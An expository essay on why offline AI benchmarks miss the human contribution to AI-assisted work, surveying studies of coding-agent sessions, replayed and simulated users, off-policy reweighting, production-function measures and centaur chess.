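# Measuring the human contribution to AI-assisted work that offline evaluations miss

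## What an offline evaluation measures and what a working partner adds

An offline evaluation tests an AI system on fixed tasks or recorded data, with no real person taking part while the system works. Most published measures of AI ability have this form. Researchers collect a set of problems, run a model on each one, and have a program or a scoring rubric grade the results, which gives an AI-only score. In much everyday use of AI, a person also explains the job, corrects drafts, reconsiders and decides when to stop. A live project is real work with real consequences, in which the person's goals and knowledge change along the way. The team score measures what the person and the AI achieve together, and the human contribution is the team score minus the AI-only score. Offline evaluations leave out this contribution by design, and the methods that measure it cost more and have their own sources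 of error.

### One feature, from request to commit

Suppose a developer maintains a large library's website, which has ten years of code. Readers complain about the endless list of search results, so the developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, to add pagination.

By then the developer has already chosen this complaint over others in the queue, some of which looked too delicate to hand over or not worth fixing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a rough idea of who decides what after that point. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions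 (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The count excludes the choice to open a session for this task rather than another, because that choice comes before the transcript begins.

The request is also incomplete. The developer knows that librarians send each other links to particular pages of results, so the site needs numbered pages with stable addresses, but nothing in the code records this. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, in which an agent took pagination to mean infinite scroll when the developer wanted explicit page navigation. They searched 20,574 real coding sessions for breakdowns that the developer had corrected or complained about, and kept 16,118 breakdowns after filtering. In 27% of these, the agent had misread what the developer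 wanted, and in 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left a consequential gap in the request.

In a working session, a coding agent can ask the developer for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification on only about 3% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and the work that follows it, and users interrupted it somewhat more often than that. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the agent paused more often than people interrupted it, so the balance seems to depend on whose sessions are studied. The agent in Anthropic's sample most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which is a question only the developer can answer.

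Here the agent does not ask, and it produces a first draft with infinite scroll. The developer rejects the draft and tells the agent about the shared links. Such pushback is routine. Baumann and colleagues counted a correction, rejection or failure report after roughly 46% of prompts, or 50% when they included interruptions.

Once the numbered pages work, the developer tries them and notices that the first page is full of irrelevant titles. Better ranking would help readers more than page numbers, so the goal changes. In Anthropic's sample of logs, only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements, while 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. But one such change can make everything the agent has produced so far irrelevant.

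At the end, the developer reads the code and commits some of it to the project. Across the *SWE-chat* sessions, 59% of the code agents produced ended up in a commit.

Telling the agent that infinite scroll is wrong is feedback. Deciding that ranking matters more than page numbers, or that the code is now good enough, is judgement. An intervention stops the agent, redirects it or takes over the work. One typed sentence can combine all three, but judgement may also leave no trace. A developer who silently discards a draft, or repairs it by hand, leaves nothing in the chat that Tang and colleagues could have counted.

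### What an AI-only score establishes

The offline counterpart of this episode is a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from the issue trackers of open-source projects. The agent receives a problem description and a copy of the code, works alone and submits a patch, which a program then tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how scores on the benchmark, released in August 2024, became standard in announcements of new models before contamination made the scores unreliable.

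A high score on an uncontaminated test of this kind shows that a particular model, with particular tools and a particular budget, can get from a written specification to a result that passes a stated check, with nobody helping. Because the tasks stay the same, anyone can run the next model on them and compare. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A study that had to recruit new people for each model would have struggled to keep up. Automatic grading also saves time and money. The research institute RAND found that its best automatic grader did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, for several orders of magnitude less of both.

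Passing a benchmark's automatic tests does not show that anybody would use the result. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. They were also inconsistent with past decisions, accepting only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had in fact adopted, and the estimate of about half is adjusted for this.

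The models in METR's study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate describes older models. It still matters that each agent had one attempt and no feedback from a reviewer, whereas a human contributor would normally revise. For that reason, METR declines to call the gap a limit on what agents can do. A round of feedback would have closed some of the gap, but the study doesn't show how much.

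Leaving out conversation can also make the tests themselves faulty. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, some because the hidden tests enforced details missing from the prompt. OpenAI attributes the problem to the source material, issues and patches that came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. Without those exchanges, some tasks don't contain enough information for anyone to solve them reliably.

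### Who needs the missing part

Forecasters of automated AI research need to measure the human contribution because it can limit how fast projects move. Suppose agents write all of a laboratory's code, but every project still waits for a researcher to choose the experiment and throw out the bad results. Faster agents then shorten only part of each project, and past some point the researcher's hours limit its speed. Benchmark trends don't measure those hours. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Anthropic describes the setting as idealised, with no human interaction and no real-world consequences. Joel Becker of METR also raised a problem with using human working time as the measure, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer's summary of his talk. An expert who is new to a task may take much longer than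 one who knows the work. METR advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence.

If a firm deploys AI and keeps a person in the workflow, the pair should beat both the person alone (the human-only score) and the AI alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) points out that the firm observes neither of these once the pair is at work. In that paper's clinical data, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it, but they did not beat the model alone. A hospital that had only compared clinicians with and without AI could have wrongly judged whether to keep the arrangement. The data come from reader studies, in which clinicians assess a prepared set of cases, so they do not establish how the pair would do on a ward.

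AI-only rankings can also mislead a firm choosing between models. In *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), models either did seven work tasks themselves or wrote guidance for a weaker language model that then did them. On five of the tasks, the model that did the task best was not the best assistant. On three, the weaker model did better with no guidance. However, a person might well ignore bad advice that a weak model follows.

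Safety assessors ask what a person can do with AI that they could not do without it. This difference is called uplift, and it is measured as the team score minus the human-only score. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, observe that tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing a biological weapon, are in essence already tests of a human-AI team, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. A model that fails at step six of a procedure gets a low AI-only score, but it may still help a person a great deal with the other steps if that person can do step six unaided.

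### The case for testing the team

The argument for evaluating human-AI teams grew out of economics. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, traced the ambition to build human-like machines to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game and warned against aiming AI at imitating and replacing people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, applied this warning to benchmarks and called for "centaur evaluations", in which a human and an AI solve a task jointly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page, *AI should not be an imitation game*, adds that the interface and the scoring rule must be explicit, and that the rule should cover budgets of human time and computing. Proponents argue that models quickly saturate exam-style tests, and that such tests cannot show whether a user can follow an explanation or check an output. They also argue that developers improve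 what they measure, so testing AI as a replacement for people will lead developers to build replacements.

Kulveit and colleagues share that last worry, but they also expect team tests to reward abilities that present benchmarks neglect, such as asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or leaving the user better informed. They would keep standalone tests for cheap screening, as the lowest of three tiers. Their example is the self-driving car, which needs testing by itself but also shares the road with human drivers and has human operators watching it. For a first trial they suggest using real issues from open-source projects under four conditions: a human alone, an AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns. Researchers would record the issues resolved, the time taken, whether participants were right to accept or override the AI, and how well participants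 solved problems unaided before and after.

These papers combine two claims that deserve different degrees of confidence. The first is that an AI-only score is a poor guide to the team score. The clinical data support this, as does an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), which Kulveit and colleagues cite. In that experiment, maximising a model's own accuracy could make the team perform worse because people found the more complex model hard to predict. The second claim is that benchmarks steer AI as a whole towards replacing workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue this from economic theory and from the general influence of benchmarks on research, but they offer no case in which a different benchmark led to a different effect on jobs. Measuring the human contribution does not require settling this second claim.

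The human contribution to AI-assisted work can be measured. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave programming tasks to 45 people and to language models of that time. The models alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, the people alone 18.89%, and people with AI 31.11%. Luo and colleagues designed the tasks so that models working alone would fail, so the gap between models alone and people with AI is not an estimate of what people add to ordinary work.

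### Cost, noise and the shrinking human part

Proponents concede that team tests are expensive, because researchers have to obtain ethical approval and recruit, train and pay participants. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also notes that many machine-learning groups have little experience of designing experiments. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (2026), which is sympathetic to the idea, recommends starting with surveys, agent logs and case studies, and paying for team tests only where these methods give a strong signal.

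Kulveit and colleagues answer that laboratories could share platforms, outsource the recruitment of participants as drug companies do for clinical trials, and use simulated people for early screening. They point to LMArena, a leaderboard based on crowdsourced votes. It is a weaker precedent than it seems because choosing between two answers takes a moment, while a live project can take weeks. The Stanford project would use crowd work, competitions and A/B tests, which compare versions of a product among people already using it. A/B tests address the objection better because those people would be doing the work anyway.

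A study costs less if the experimenter estimates how long each task would have taken without AI instead of measuring it, but the results are less reliable. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of 50 tasks that take a person with AI an hour each on average, for a total of 50 paid hours, and warns that humans and AIs are both bad at such estimates. *Cyborg evals*, another LessWrong post, argues that even a measured human-only score would mislead, because an engineer today who puts AI aside would be significantly slower than an engineer from before language models.

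The other standing complaint about evaluations with people is that their results are noisy and hard to reproduce, because people differ in skill, motivation and strategy. Belz and colleagues (2023), quoted by the voice-AI company Cekura, reviewed five years of human evaluations in language research and estimated that others could repeat 5% of them, or about 20% with help from the original researchers. In response, Kulveit and colleagues recommend standard methods from experimental psychology, such as having each participant work under every condition, recruiting enough participants, and reporting who they were. They would also use the variation between people to test whether an AI adapts to different users.

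That reply is reasonable, but it makes the result depend partly on who participates. In Anthropic's coding sessions, people whom the classifier rated as novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for those rated intermediate or better. A team score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the people in the team. An offline evaluation can also be repeatable and still wrong, since a broken task in SWE-Bench Pro produces the same wrong result every time.

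Users keep correcting and interrupting coding agents even as the agents do more of the work. This bears on another objection, that people matter now but will matter less each month, so AI-only tests will soon suffice. Some evidence supports the objection. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. In *SWE-chat*, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% some months later. But Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back about as often in these heavily automated sessions as in others, and that the rate of interruptions held steady over time. Experienced Claude Code users let more actions through without approval than beginners do, but they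 also interrupt more often, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

Counting interventions cannot settle the objection that the human part is shrinking, because three interventions may be worth more than five. Whether it is shrinking depends on the gap between the team score and the AI-only score, and an AI-only test measures only the second. If a task arrives fully specified and the AI already solves it every time, a person can add nothing to the score and the offline test is enough. But the test cannot record the person's main contribution in the library example, which was to see that the library needed better ranking, not page numbers. The objection already holds for the clinicians who could not improve on their model, though it took a comparison with the team to show this.

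## Why a person's part in a live project is hard to simulate

An evaluator who wants to know what a person adds, without recruiting people for every test, can replay what somebody said in an earlier session or use a simulated user, a language model told to play the person who works with the AI under test. Both methods miss part of what the developer did in the library example, for six reasons. People react to what the AI has just done. They know things nobody has written down. They form some preferences only when they see a draft. They change over weeks of work, they check more or less carefully depending on what is at stake, and they can correct only what they can see.

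### Recorded replies expire

People write each message in response to the one before it, so if a new model answers the opening request differently, the next recorded message replies to something the new model never did. In the library session, the developer's second message rejected infinite scroll. If that session were replayed with a better agent that built numbered pages at the first attempt, the agent would receive a complaint about a feature it had not built, and it might damage working code trying to respond.

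*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this happens in recorded conversations where one person questions another about a passage of text. In one conversation, the questioner asks for a band's first song, hears the title and then asks, "How did it fare?" If a model fails to find the song, "it" refers to nothing. Across 100 conversations, which averaged about seven questions each, 23% of the recorded questions became invalid once the model's own answers replaced the original ones. The model could only pick out a span of text or decline to answer, whereas a coding agent has far more ways to depart from the record.

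The longer a session runs, the less likely its recorded replies are to stay usable. Suppose, for illustration, that each new turn leaves the recorded reply usable with probability 0.9, independently of the other turns, and that the first unusable reply makes the rest of the session unusable. Then fewer than half of sessions would still be usable after seven turns, 35% (0.9¹⁰) after 10, and 12% after 20. Keeping half of them usable for 20 turns would require a probability of almost 0.97 per turn. The assumption about the first unusable reply is too strict, because a message such as "run the tests again" may still fit after an earlier one has not.

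For a long time evaluators mostly accepted the mismatch. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard way to score task-oriented dialogue systems, in which evaluators combined recorded user lines with the new system's replies and checked by rule whether the system had supplied the requested information. Another option is to show the model the original answers as if it had given them. The recorded questions then make sense, but the model is continuing a conversation it never had. When Li and colleagues had people question four models directly, those people judged BERT slightly more accurate than GraphFlow (82.6% against 81.0%), but GraphFlow scored higher on the test with the original answers.

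Replaying recorded user messages can change many individual results while barely changing the average. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations with a simulated user that reacted to each reply. It then took pairs of models where one had passed a scenario and the other had failed it, and gave each model the user messages from the other's conversation. With the swapped messages, 45.8% of the failures became passes and 54.2% of the passes became failures. When a model received the user messages from its own earlier run, only 3.6% of verdicts changed. Yet the overall pass rate under replay was 35.0%, close to the 36.5% with reactive users. The experiment shows that recorded messages reflect the model that prompted them, but because all the users were simulated, it does not show how much real people's messages would differ.

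Careful writing can keep a script usable for longer than the calculation suggests. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) wrote 25 user messages designed to draw predictable replies. The messages asked for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and mentioned signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse in passing. One of the researchers read 30 complete conversations, five for each of six models, and found them all coherent apart from small slips, such as a user who went on planning a trip after the model had declined to help with it. The script stayed usable because the user's next message hardly depended on the model's reply, but in a live project the most important messages do depend on it.

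Replay is also still valid for some questions about the model itself. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replayed recorded user messages while altering the assistant's earlier turns, to test whether a model's own history affects its final answer. The results hold for the user messages as recorded, but they exclude any effect of the user adapting. That adaptation is a large part of what an evaluator of human-AI teams needs to measure.

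### Reweighting old sessions

In some recorded sessions, the old agent happened to do what the new one would have done, so the person's reactions are still valid. Off-policy evaluation is a statistical method that gives those sessions more weight. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) describes it as a way to estimate how a new policy would perform without deploying it. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

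For a session of T turns, the weight is

w = [π(a₁|h₁) / μ(a₁|h₁)] × … × [π(a_T|h_T) / μ(a_T|h_T)]

where a is the action taken at a turn, h is everything that happened before it, μ is the probability that the old agent would take that action, and π is the probability that the new agent would. Multiplying each session's score by its weight and averaging the results gives an estimate of the new agent's score. The formula contains no term for the person. Given the same history, the person would reply in the same way whichever agent was at work, so the probabilities of the human replies cancel. In principle, then, the evaluator can estimate a team score without any model of human behaviour.

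The method requires overlap, meaning the old agent must have had some chance of doing anything the new one might do. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, express this as requiring the ratio π/μ to be finite. If the old agent never showed the developer two working prototypes side by side, the logs contain no reactions to that, and reweighting them cannot supply any. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) explains that overlap is hard to secure when the possible actions are continuous or when each situation has many features. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, add that analysts often include more variables to make a comparison fairer, which makes overlap harder to satisfy. In a software project, the situation includes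 everything said and built so far, so hardly any two sessions match after the first few turns.

Even with overlap, the weights soon become very unequal. Suppose, again for illustration, that the old agent asks a question on 20% of turns and the new one on 38%, and the two are otherwise identical. A turn with a question then has a weight of 0.38/0.20, or 1.9, and a turn without one has a weight of 0.62/0.80, or 0.775. The average weight is 1, and the average squared weight is about 1.2. If the turns are independent, the average squared weight for a whole session is 1.2 raised to the power of the number of turns, or about 38 after 20 turns.

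That number determines how useful the data are. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) defines the effective sample size through a ratio of variances. Here it is roughly the number of fresh sessions with the new agent that would give an equally precise estimate. When the weights average 1, it is approximately the number of recorded sessions divided by the average squared weight. It falls to about 16% of the recorded sessions after 10 turns and about 2.6% after 20, at which point 1,000 recorded sessions give about as precise an estimate as 26 fresh ones. This figure is only a guide, because the derivation in the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) treats the spread of the scores as unrelated to the weights. But the two agents in the example differ in just one habit, while two successive models would differ in many.

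Guo and colleagues proved that the number of sessions needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, and they named dialogue systems among the applications at risk. They also showed that the problem is manageable if the new policy changes only one short routine, because the other decisions have a weight of 1 and don't affect the product. A firm that changes only how its agent asks for permission to delete files, which happens once or twice a session, could therefore learn a good deal from old logs.

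*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposes avoiding the long product by comparing how often each policy reaches a given state, which removes the dependence on session length. Liu and colleagues found conditions under which such estimators do much better on long sequences, but also constructed two-step examples in which the estimators do worse. The approach requires different sessions to pass through the same states, but a project described by its full history never returns to a state. In *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to small talk and conversations about booking flights. They acknowledged that logs can hardly cover what a new system might say, and used a pretrained language model to fill the gaps. Their estimates matched human ratings more closely than earlier automatic methods did, but the conversations were far narrower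 than a software project.

According to *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021), reweighted logs suffer from high variance, while simulated users avoid that variance but introduce bias, because their preferences may differ from those of real people. Most of the remaining reasons that a person's part is hard to simulate are sources of this bias.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

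A simulated user can respond to anything, so its replies, unlike recorded ones, can still fit when the conversation changes. But it can draw only on its instructions, the conversation and what its language model learned in training, and a person on a long project knows a lot that isn't in any of these.

In METR's 2025 trial, developers did real tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed on some tasks and not on others (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). One participant was the sole active maintainer of jsdom, a JavaScript project of just over a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser. This developer had worked on maintaining it since 2012 and completed 19 tasks, nine of them with AI allowed.

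One task was to write a large number of tests for known bugs. The agent had many examples in neighbouring folders, but it did not pick up the project's conventions. For instance, each test should link to the bug it covers and reproduce that bug exactly as the user reported it, not a case the agent invented. The maintainer noticed each lapse, added a rule to the prompt and tried again, until the agent produced three or four acceptable tests in a row. Then it went wrong in some new way, and the maintainer had to restart the session with the saved prompt. The maintainer had estimated that the task would take an hour, but it took four hours and 20 minutes.

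On another occasion, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated code with a numbered constant for a new kind of style rule and a made-up value for it. The specification did not include the constant, but Gemini's output still called for it, citing some wider standard. The maintainer knew that the constants in older kinds of rule were left over from a time when people designed web interfaces as if for Java, and that newer rules omit them on purpose. Another developer in the trial told Becker and colleagues that the model lacked information about the data the code would handle and the need to keep one odd line for compatibility with older versions.

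Anyone simulating the jsdom maintainer would have to put all this into the simulator's instructions. The maintainer learned that a rule needed stating only when the agent broke it. A list written beforehand would have left out some of these rules and included many that no agent would break. The trial used tools from early 2025, and current agents may well pick up a project's conventions from neighbouring files, which would shorten the list. By the end of the task, the maintainer's prompt contained many of the rules. An evaluator can therefore collect such knowledge, but only by first running sessions with the person who has it.

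### Preferences that form on seeing a draft

Sometimes a person does not know what they want until they have seen a few drafts. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is too neutral, so the user asks for a "unique" tone but cannot describe it. A very emotional draft is too much, and a toned-down one feels distant. The user realises only after seeing these drafts that the essay should be revealing but restrained, so asking about tone at the start would not have helped.

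It seems common for people to think of new requirements after seeing what an AI has produced. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) traced where the requirements came from in 638 real conversations with chatbots. They classified a random sample of 30 requirements that users had introduced, and where the AI had influenced the user, the trigger was most often (60%) something it had supplied, such as a draft. A participant in the formative study for *DuetUI* (2025), a paper on people and agents building interfaces together, said, "after I see something, I might have different ideas."

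People's standards shift in the same way when they grade AI output. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), participants needed criteria to grade but had to do some grading to work those criteria out, and they added new ones when they met new kinds of bad output. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes but questions what they mean. Domain experts had stated detailed criteria before seeing any output, and some themes became less common afterwards, perhaps because the examples had narrowed people's attention. The changes might therefore be reactions to those particular outputs rather than improvements in the criteria.

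The distinction matters little for simulation, since in both cases a fixed list of preferences would be wrong by the second draft. It matters more for scoring, because if a preference is only a reaction to one draft, grading the final product against it favours the AI that wrote that draft.

### Changes over weeks, and real stakes

A person who has worked with an agent for two months treats it differently from someone who started yesterday. As described above, Anthropic's staff came to intervene less often during late 2025, and experienced Claude Code users let more actions run without approval than beginners do. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions.

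A simulated user that starts every session afresh has no such history. A designer can easily give it a memory, but must also decide how good and bad experiences should change its trust. Usage logs are a poor guide to this, because the people, tasks and models in them can all change at once. The designer also cannot assume that users learn steadily. Becker and colleagues found no clear learning effect over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, the AI code editor used in the trial. At the end, the developers still believed that AI had sped them up, although it had slowed them down.

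Habit can set in much faster. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Anthropic suspects that many people click without reading. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone does not show how often users approve a bad one. But it suggests that a simulated user who weighs every request would be more careful than many real users.

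But real stakes can make people more careful about what they accept. In METR's trial, three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions on average. They would have to maintain any code they accepted. The jsdom maintainer thought the agent's lapses in style would hardly matter in a throwaway project, but that consistency was important in one as large as jsdom.

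Li and colleagues' crowd workers had no such reason to care. If a question began with "when" and the model answered with a date, they tended to mark the answer correct without checking the passage. The researchers had to bring in a second group of annotators to check. The two studies differ in task, pay and participants, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of stakes. Taking part in a study can also make people more careful. The jsdom maintainer, who was paid $150 an hour and had to record the screen, was less inclined to get distracted, knowing that somebody might watch. A simulated user has nothing at stake, so the designer has to choose how carefully it checks. If the test is meant to measure how many errors people catch, that choice largely determines the result.

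### Correcting only what is visible

The developer in the library example noticed the irrelevant titles by trying the finished page. Faults that are not visible on the page are harder to correct, even for a careful checker. Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Observability Gap*, studied this with an agent that wrote code to build a three-dimensional scene of a house with trees and cars. A human evaluator saw only the rendered picture and gave feedback on it. Wang and Wang did ten runs at each of three levels of detail in the instructions, and no run produced a fully correct scene.

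In the clearest case, the agent had included the ground in its collision check, the list of objects that must not touch. Every tree and car touches the ground, so the program kept rejecting positions until it ran out of time, and objects were missing from the picture. When the evaluator reported this, the agent rearranged its code and left the house out of the check, and objects overlapped in the next picture. When the evaluator reported the overlap, the agent put everything back into the check, including the ground, and objects went missing again. Each comment was accurate, but the cause was not visible in the picture. Wang and Wang then added a single instruction about the code, to leave the ground out of the check, and in three separate tests the agent produced a correct scene within three cycles. The study had one evaluator, one task and one family of models, so it shows how this failure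 can happen but not how common it is.

A simulated user can easily be too helpful. If its instructions contain the full solution, or if it can read code the real person would never open, it may identify the cause immediately and make the team look better than it would be with the real person. The evaluator has to limit the simulator to what that person would see, which depends on the interface and on how much time the person has to look.

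### Is simulation impossible?

Most of the six causes make the human part of a live project hard to simulate, but not impossible in principle. An evaluator can collect unwritten rules from real sessions, give the simulator a memory that lasts for weeks, restrict what it sees, and adjust how often it checks to match real users. This takes a lot of work and requires measuring real people first.

Preferences that form in reaction to a draft are harder to simulate. The library's developer had not formed the judgement that ranking mattered more until trying the numbered pages, so no earlier log or interview could contain it. A simulator might still guess it, since many people would complain about a page of irrelevant titles. But where several reactions are plausible, the earlier information does not settle which one this developer would have. Evaluators can still forecast how people tend to react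 and measure how often those forecasts are wrong.

The simulator in *DiscoverLLM* partly captures how a person's preferences form during a project. It starts from a finished work, such as a story, and uses a language model to list the wants that the work satisfies and arrange them in a tree from vague to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. At first the simulated user can express only the vague wants. A more specific want becomes available when the AI names it in a question or produces something that satisfies it, and near misses also count towards making it available. In a test with 75 crowd workers, writing tasks were quicker and more satisfying with models trained with this simulator than with the baseline models, so even a simplified account of how preferences form can be useful.

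The designers acknowledge that they model how a user discovers wants, not how a user constructs them. The AI can bring out only wants that are already in the tree, and the simulated user never gives one up, unlike the library's developer. The tree also comes from a finished work, which a live project does not have.

The best reply to the claim that simulating a person is impossible is that a simulator only needs to preserve the comparison the evaluator is making, not copy the person. Suppose real people score 60 points with model A and 50 with model B. If simulated users are too patient and score 5 points higher with each model, their scores are 65 and 55, and the difference is still 10 points.

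Peart and colleagues' script worked on this principle. Every model received the same words, so differences between the models could not come from differences in the user. Four of the six models met the standard set by mental health support workers in 26 to 59% of conversations when the signs of distress came in one message, but in only 3 to 6% when they were spread out. Finding this drop did not require a lifelike user. Li and colleagues' results also give the reply some support. When each model saw its own earlier answers, the automatic scores ranked all four models in the same order as people did, even though some of the recorded questions no longer made sense.

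The errors cancel only if they are about the same size on both sides. In the *DiscoverLLM* tests, models that mainly asked clarifying questions did badly because the simulated users could not yet answer them. Simulated users who already knew what they wanted would have answered, and would probably have favoured those same models. The designer's assumption about how well people know what they want can therefore determine which model wins. When Chen and colleagues changed the language model behind their simulated user, pass rates changed by at most 4%, but this agreement does not remove the risk, because all the versions followed the same rules about how a user behaves.

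The reply is weakest for the human contribution, because the simulated user affects the team score but not the AI-only score. In the example above, model A scores 45 points alone and real people add 15, but simulated users appear to add 20. The extra 5 points do not cancel when the AI-only score is subtracted from the team score. A simulator may therefore rank two assistants correctly and still misstate how much the person adds. Only a test with real people on the same tasks can show the size of that error.

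## Choosing the quantity to measure and modelling the human contribution

An evaluator who recruits real people must first decide what to measure. A manager deciding whether to buy AI for the staff needs to compare staff using AI with staff working without it, while a manager deciding whether the staff are still needed has to compare staff using AI with the AI alone. The same data can show a large gain on the first comparison and a loss on the second.

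### The team as a production function

Economists describe a factory with a production function, a formula for output in terms of machinery and labour. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab applies the same idea to a human-AI team:

Y = f(K, L)

Here Y is the team's score on the task, K is the computing budget and L is the number of human minutes. Each AI model has its own f, and so, strictly, does each group of people and each interface. The formula gives three scores: human-only, f(0, L); AI-only, f(K, 0); and team, f(K, L). The other quantities follow from these:

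- Uplift = f(K, L) − f(0, L)
- Human contribution = f(K, L) − f(K, 0)
- Marginal value of a human minute = ∂f/∂L, the change in the score from one more minute of the person's time

Suppose people alone score 40, the AI alone scores 55 and the team scores 70. Uplift is 30 and the human contribution is 15. If the team scores 50 instead, uplift falls to 10 and the human contribution to −5. As with the clinicians described earlier, a study that only compared people with and without AI would find the gain of 10 but miss that the team scored 5 points below the AI alone.

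*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on chess, uses a related quantity, synergy, which compares the team with its stronger member. The human contribution equals synergy if the AI is the stronger member, and is larger than synergy if the person is. In the programming tasks that Luo and colleagues set, the human contribution was about 30 points but synergy was only 12, because the people could have earned most of those 30 points without AI.

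The definition of the human contribution also requires the same computing budget with and without the person. Luo and colleagues' teams used about 2.2 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes), while the AI alone used 0.5 million, so some of the 30 points might have come from extra computing. That effect seems unlikely to be large here, because even with ten attempts the AI passed only 3.11% of tasks at least once. When a researcher stepped in if the software got stuck, but gave no help with the problem itself, the pass rate rose from 0.67% to 2.89%. About two of the 30 points therefore required only somebody to keep the process running. *Cyborg evals* points out that "AI only" is a fuzzy label, since somebody always has to write the prompt and build the software around the model. Anyone publishing an AI-only score should state how much of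 this help it includes.

An employer could spend a person's wages on more computing instead, so it may prefer to compare the team with an AI that has the same total budget. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure AI ability, treats the score as a function of the money, time or tokens used. One AI-only figure is enough if the score levels off at a modest budget, but if it keeps rising, the human contribution depends on the budget. In the example above, if the person's wages would buy enough computing to raise the AI-only score from 55 to 62, the contribution at equal cost is 8 points instead of 15.

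An average can also hide how quickly the value of human time falls. Suppose ten minutes of a person's attention raise the score from 55 to 66, and another 50 minutes raise it to 70. Each of the first ten minutes adds 1.1 points on average, and each of the next 50 adds 0.08. A manager who knew only that an hour of review adds 15 points might pay for the whole hour on every task, even though most of the benefit comes from the first ten minutes.

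A firm can also combine people and AI without having them work together. METR describes a measure by Erol and colleagues that assigns each problem to a model or a human expert, whichever is expected to solve it more cheaply. If the scores of 40 and 55 are percentages of tasks solved, a firm that gave every task to whichever could solve it would solve between 55% and 95% of them, depending on how much the two sets of solved tasks overlap. A team score of 70 might therefore come from good task assignment alone. To check this, the evaluator has to keep the results for each task as well as the averages.

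### How the contribution shrank in chess

People have played chess with computer help since the 1990s, so chess has an unusually long record of what people add. From 2005 to 2008, a series of "freestyle" tournaments let players use any software they liked. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that these human-machine teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best machines. The programs were already stronger than any human player, but the players said they had learned where they were better than their program. *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a more modest human role, in which the person usually chose which program to follow when two disagreed.

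Even for those years, the size of the human contribution depends on the measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 freestyle performances with about as many by programs playing alone in the same period, scoring both with Stockfish 4, a program from 2013. Freestyle teams accounted for 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's top-ranked move, but they did slightly worse than the programs on average error size. The programs that did best on this second measure had played under slower time limits than the freestyle teams, so the two sides did not have equal computing time.

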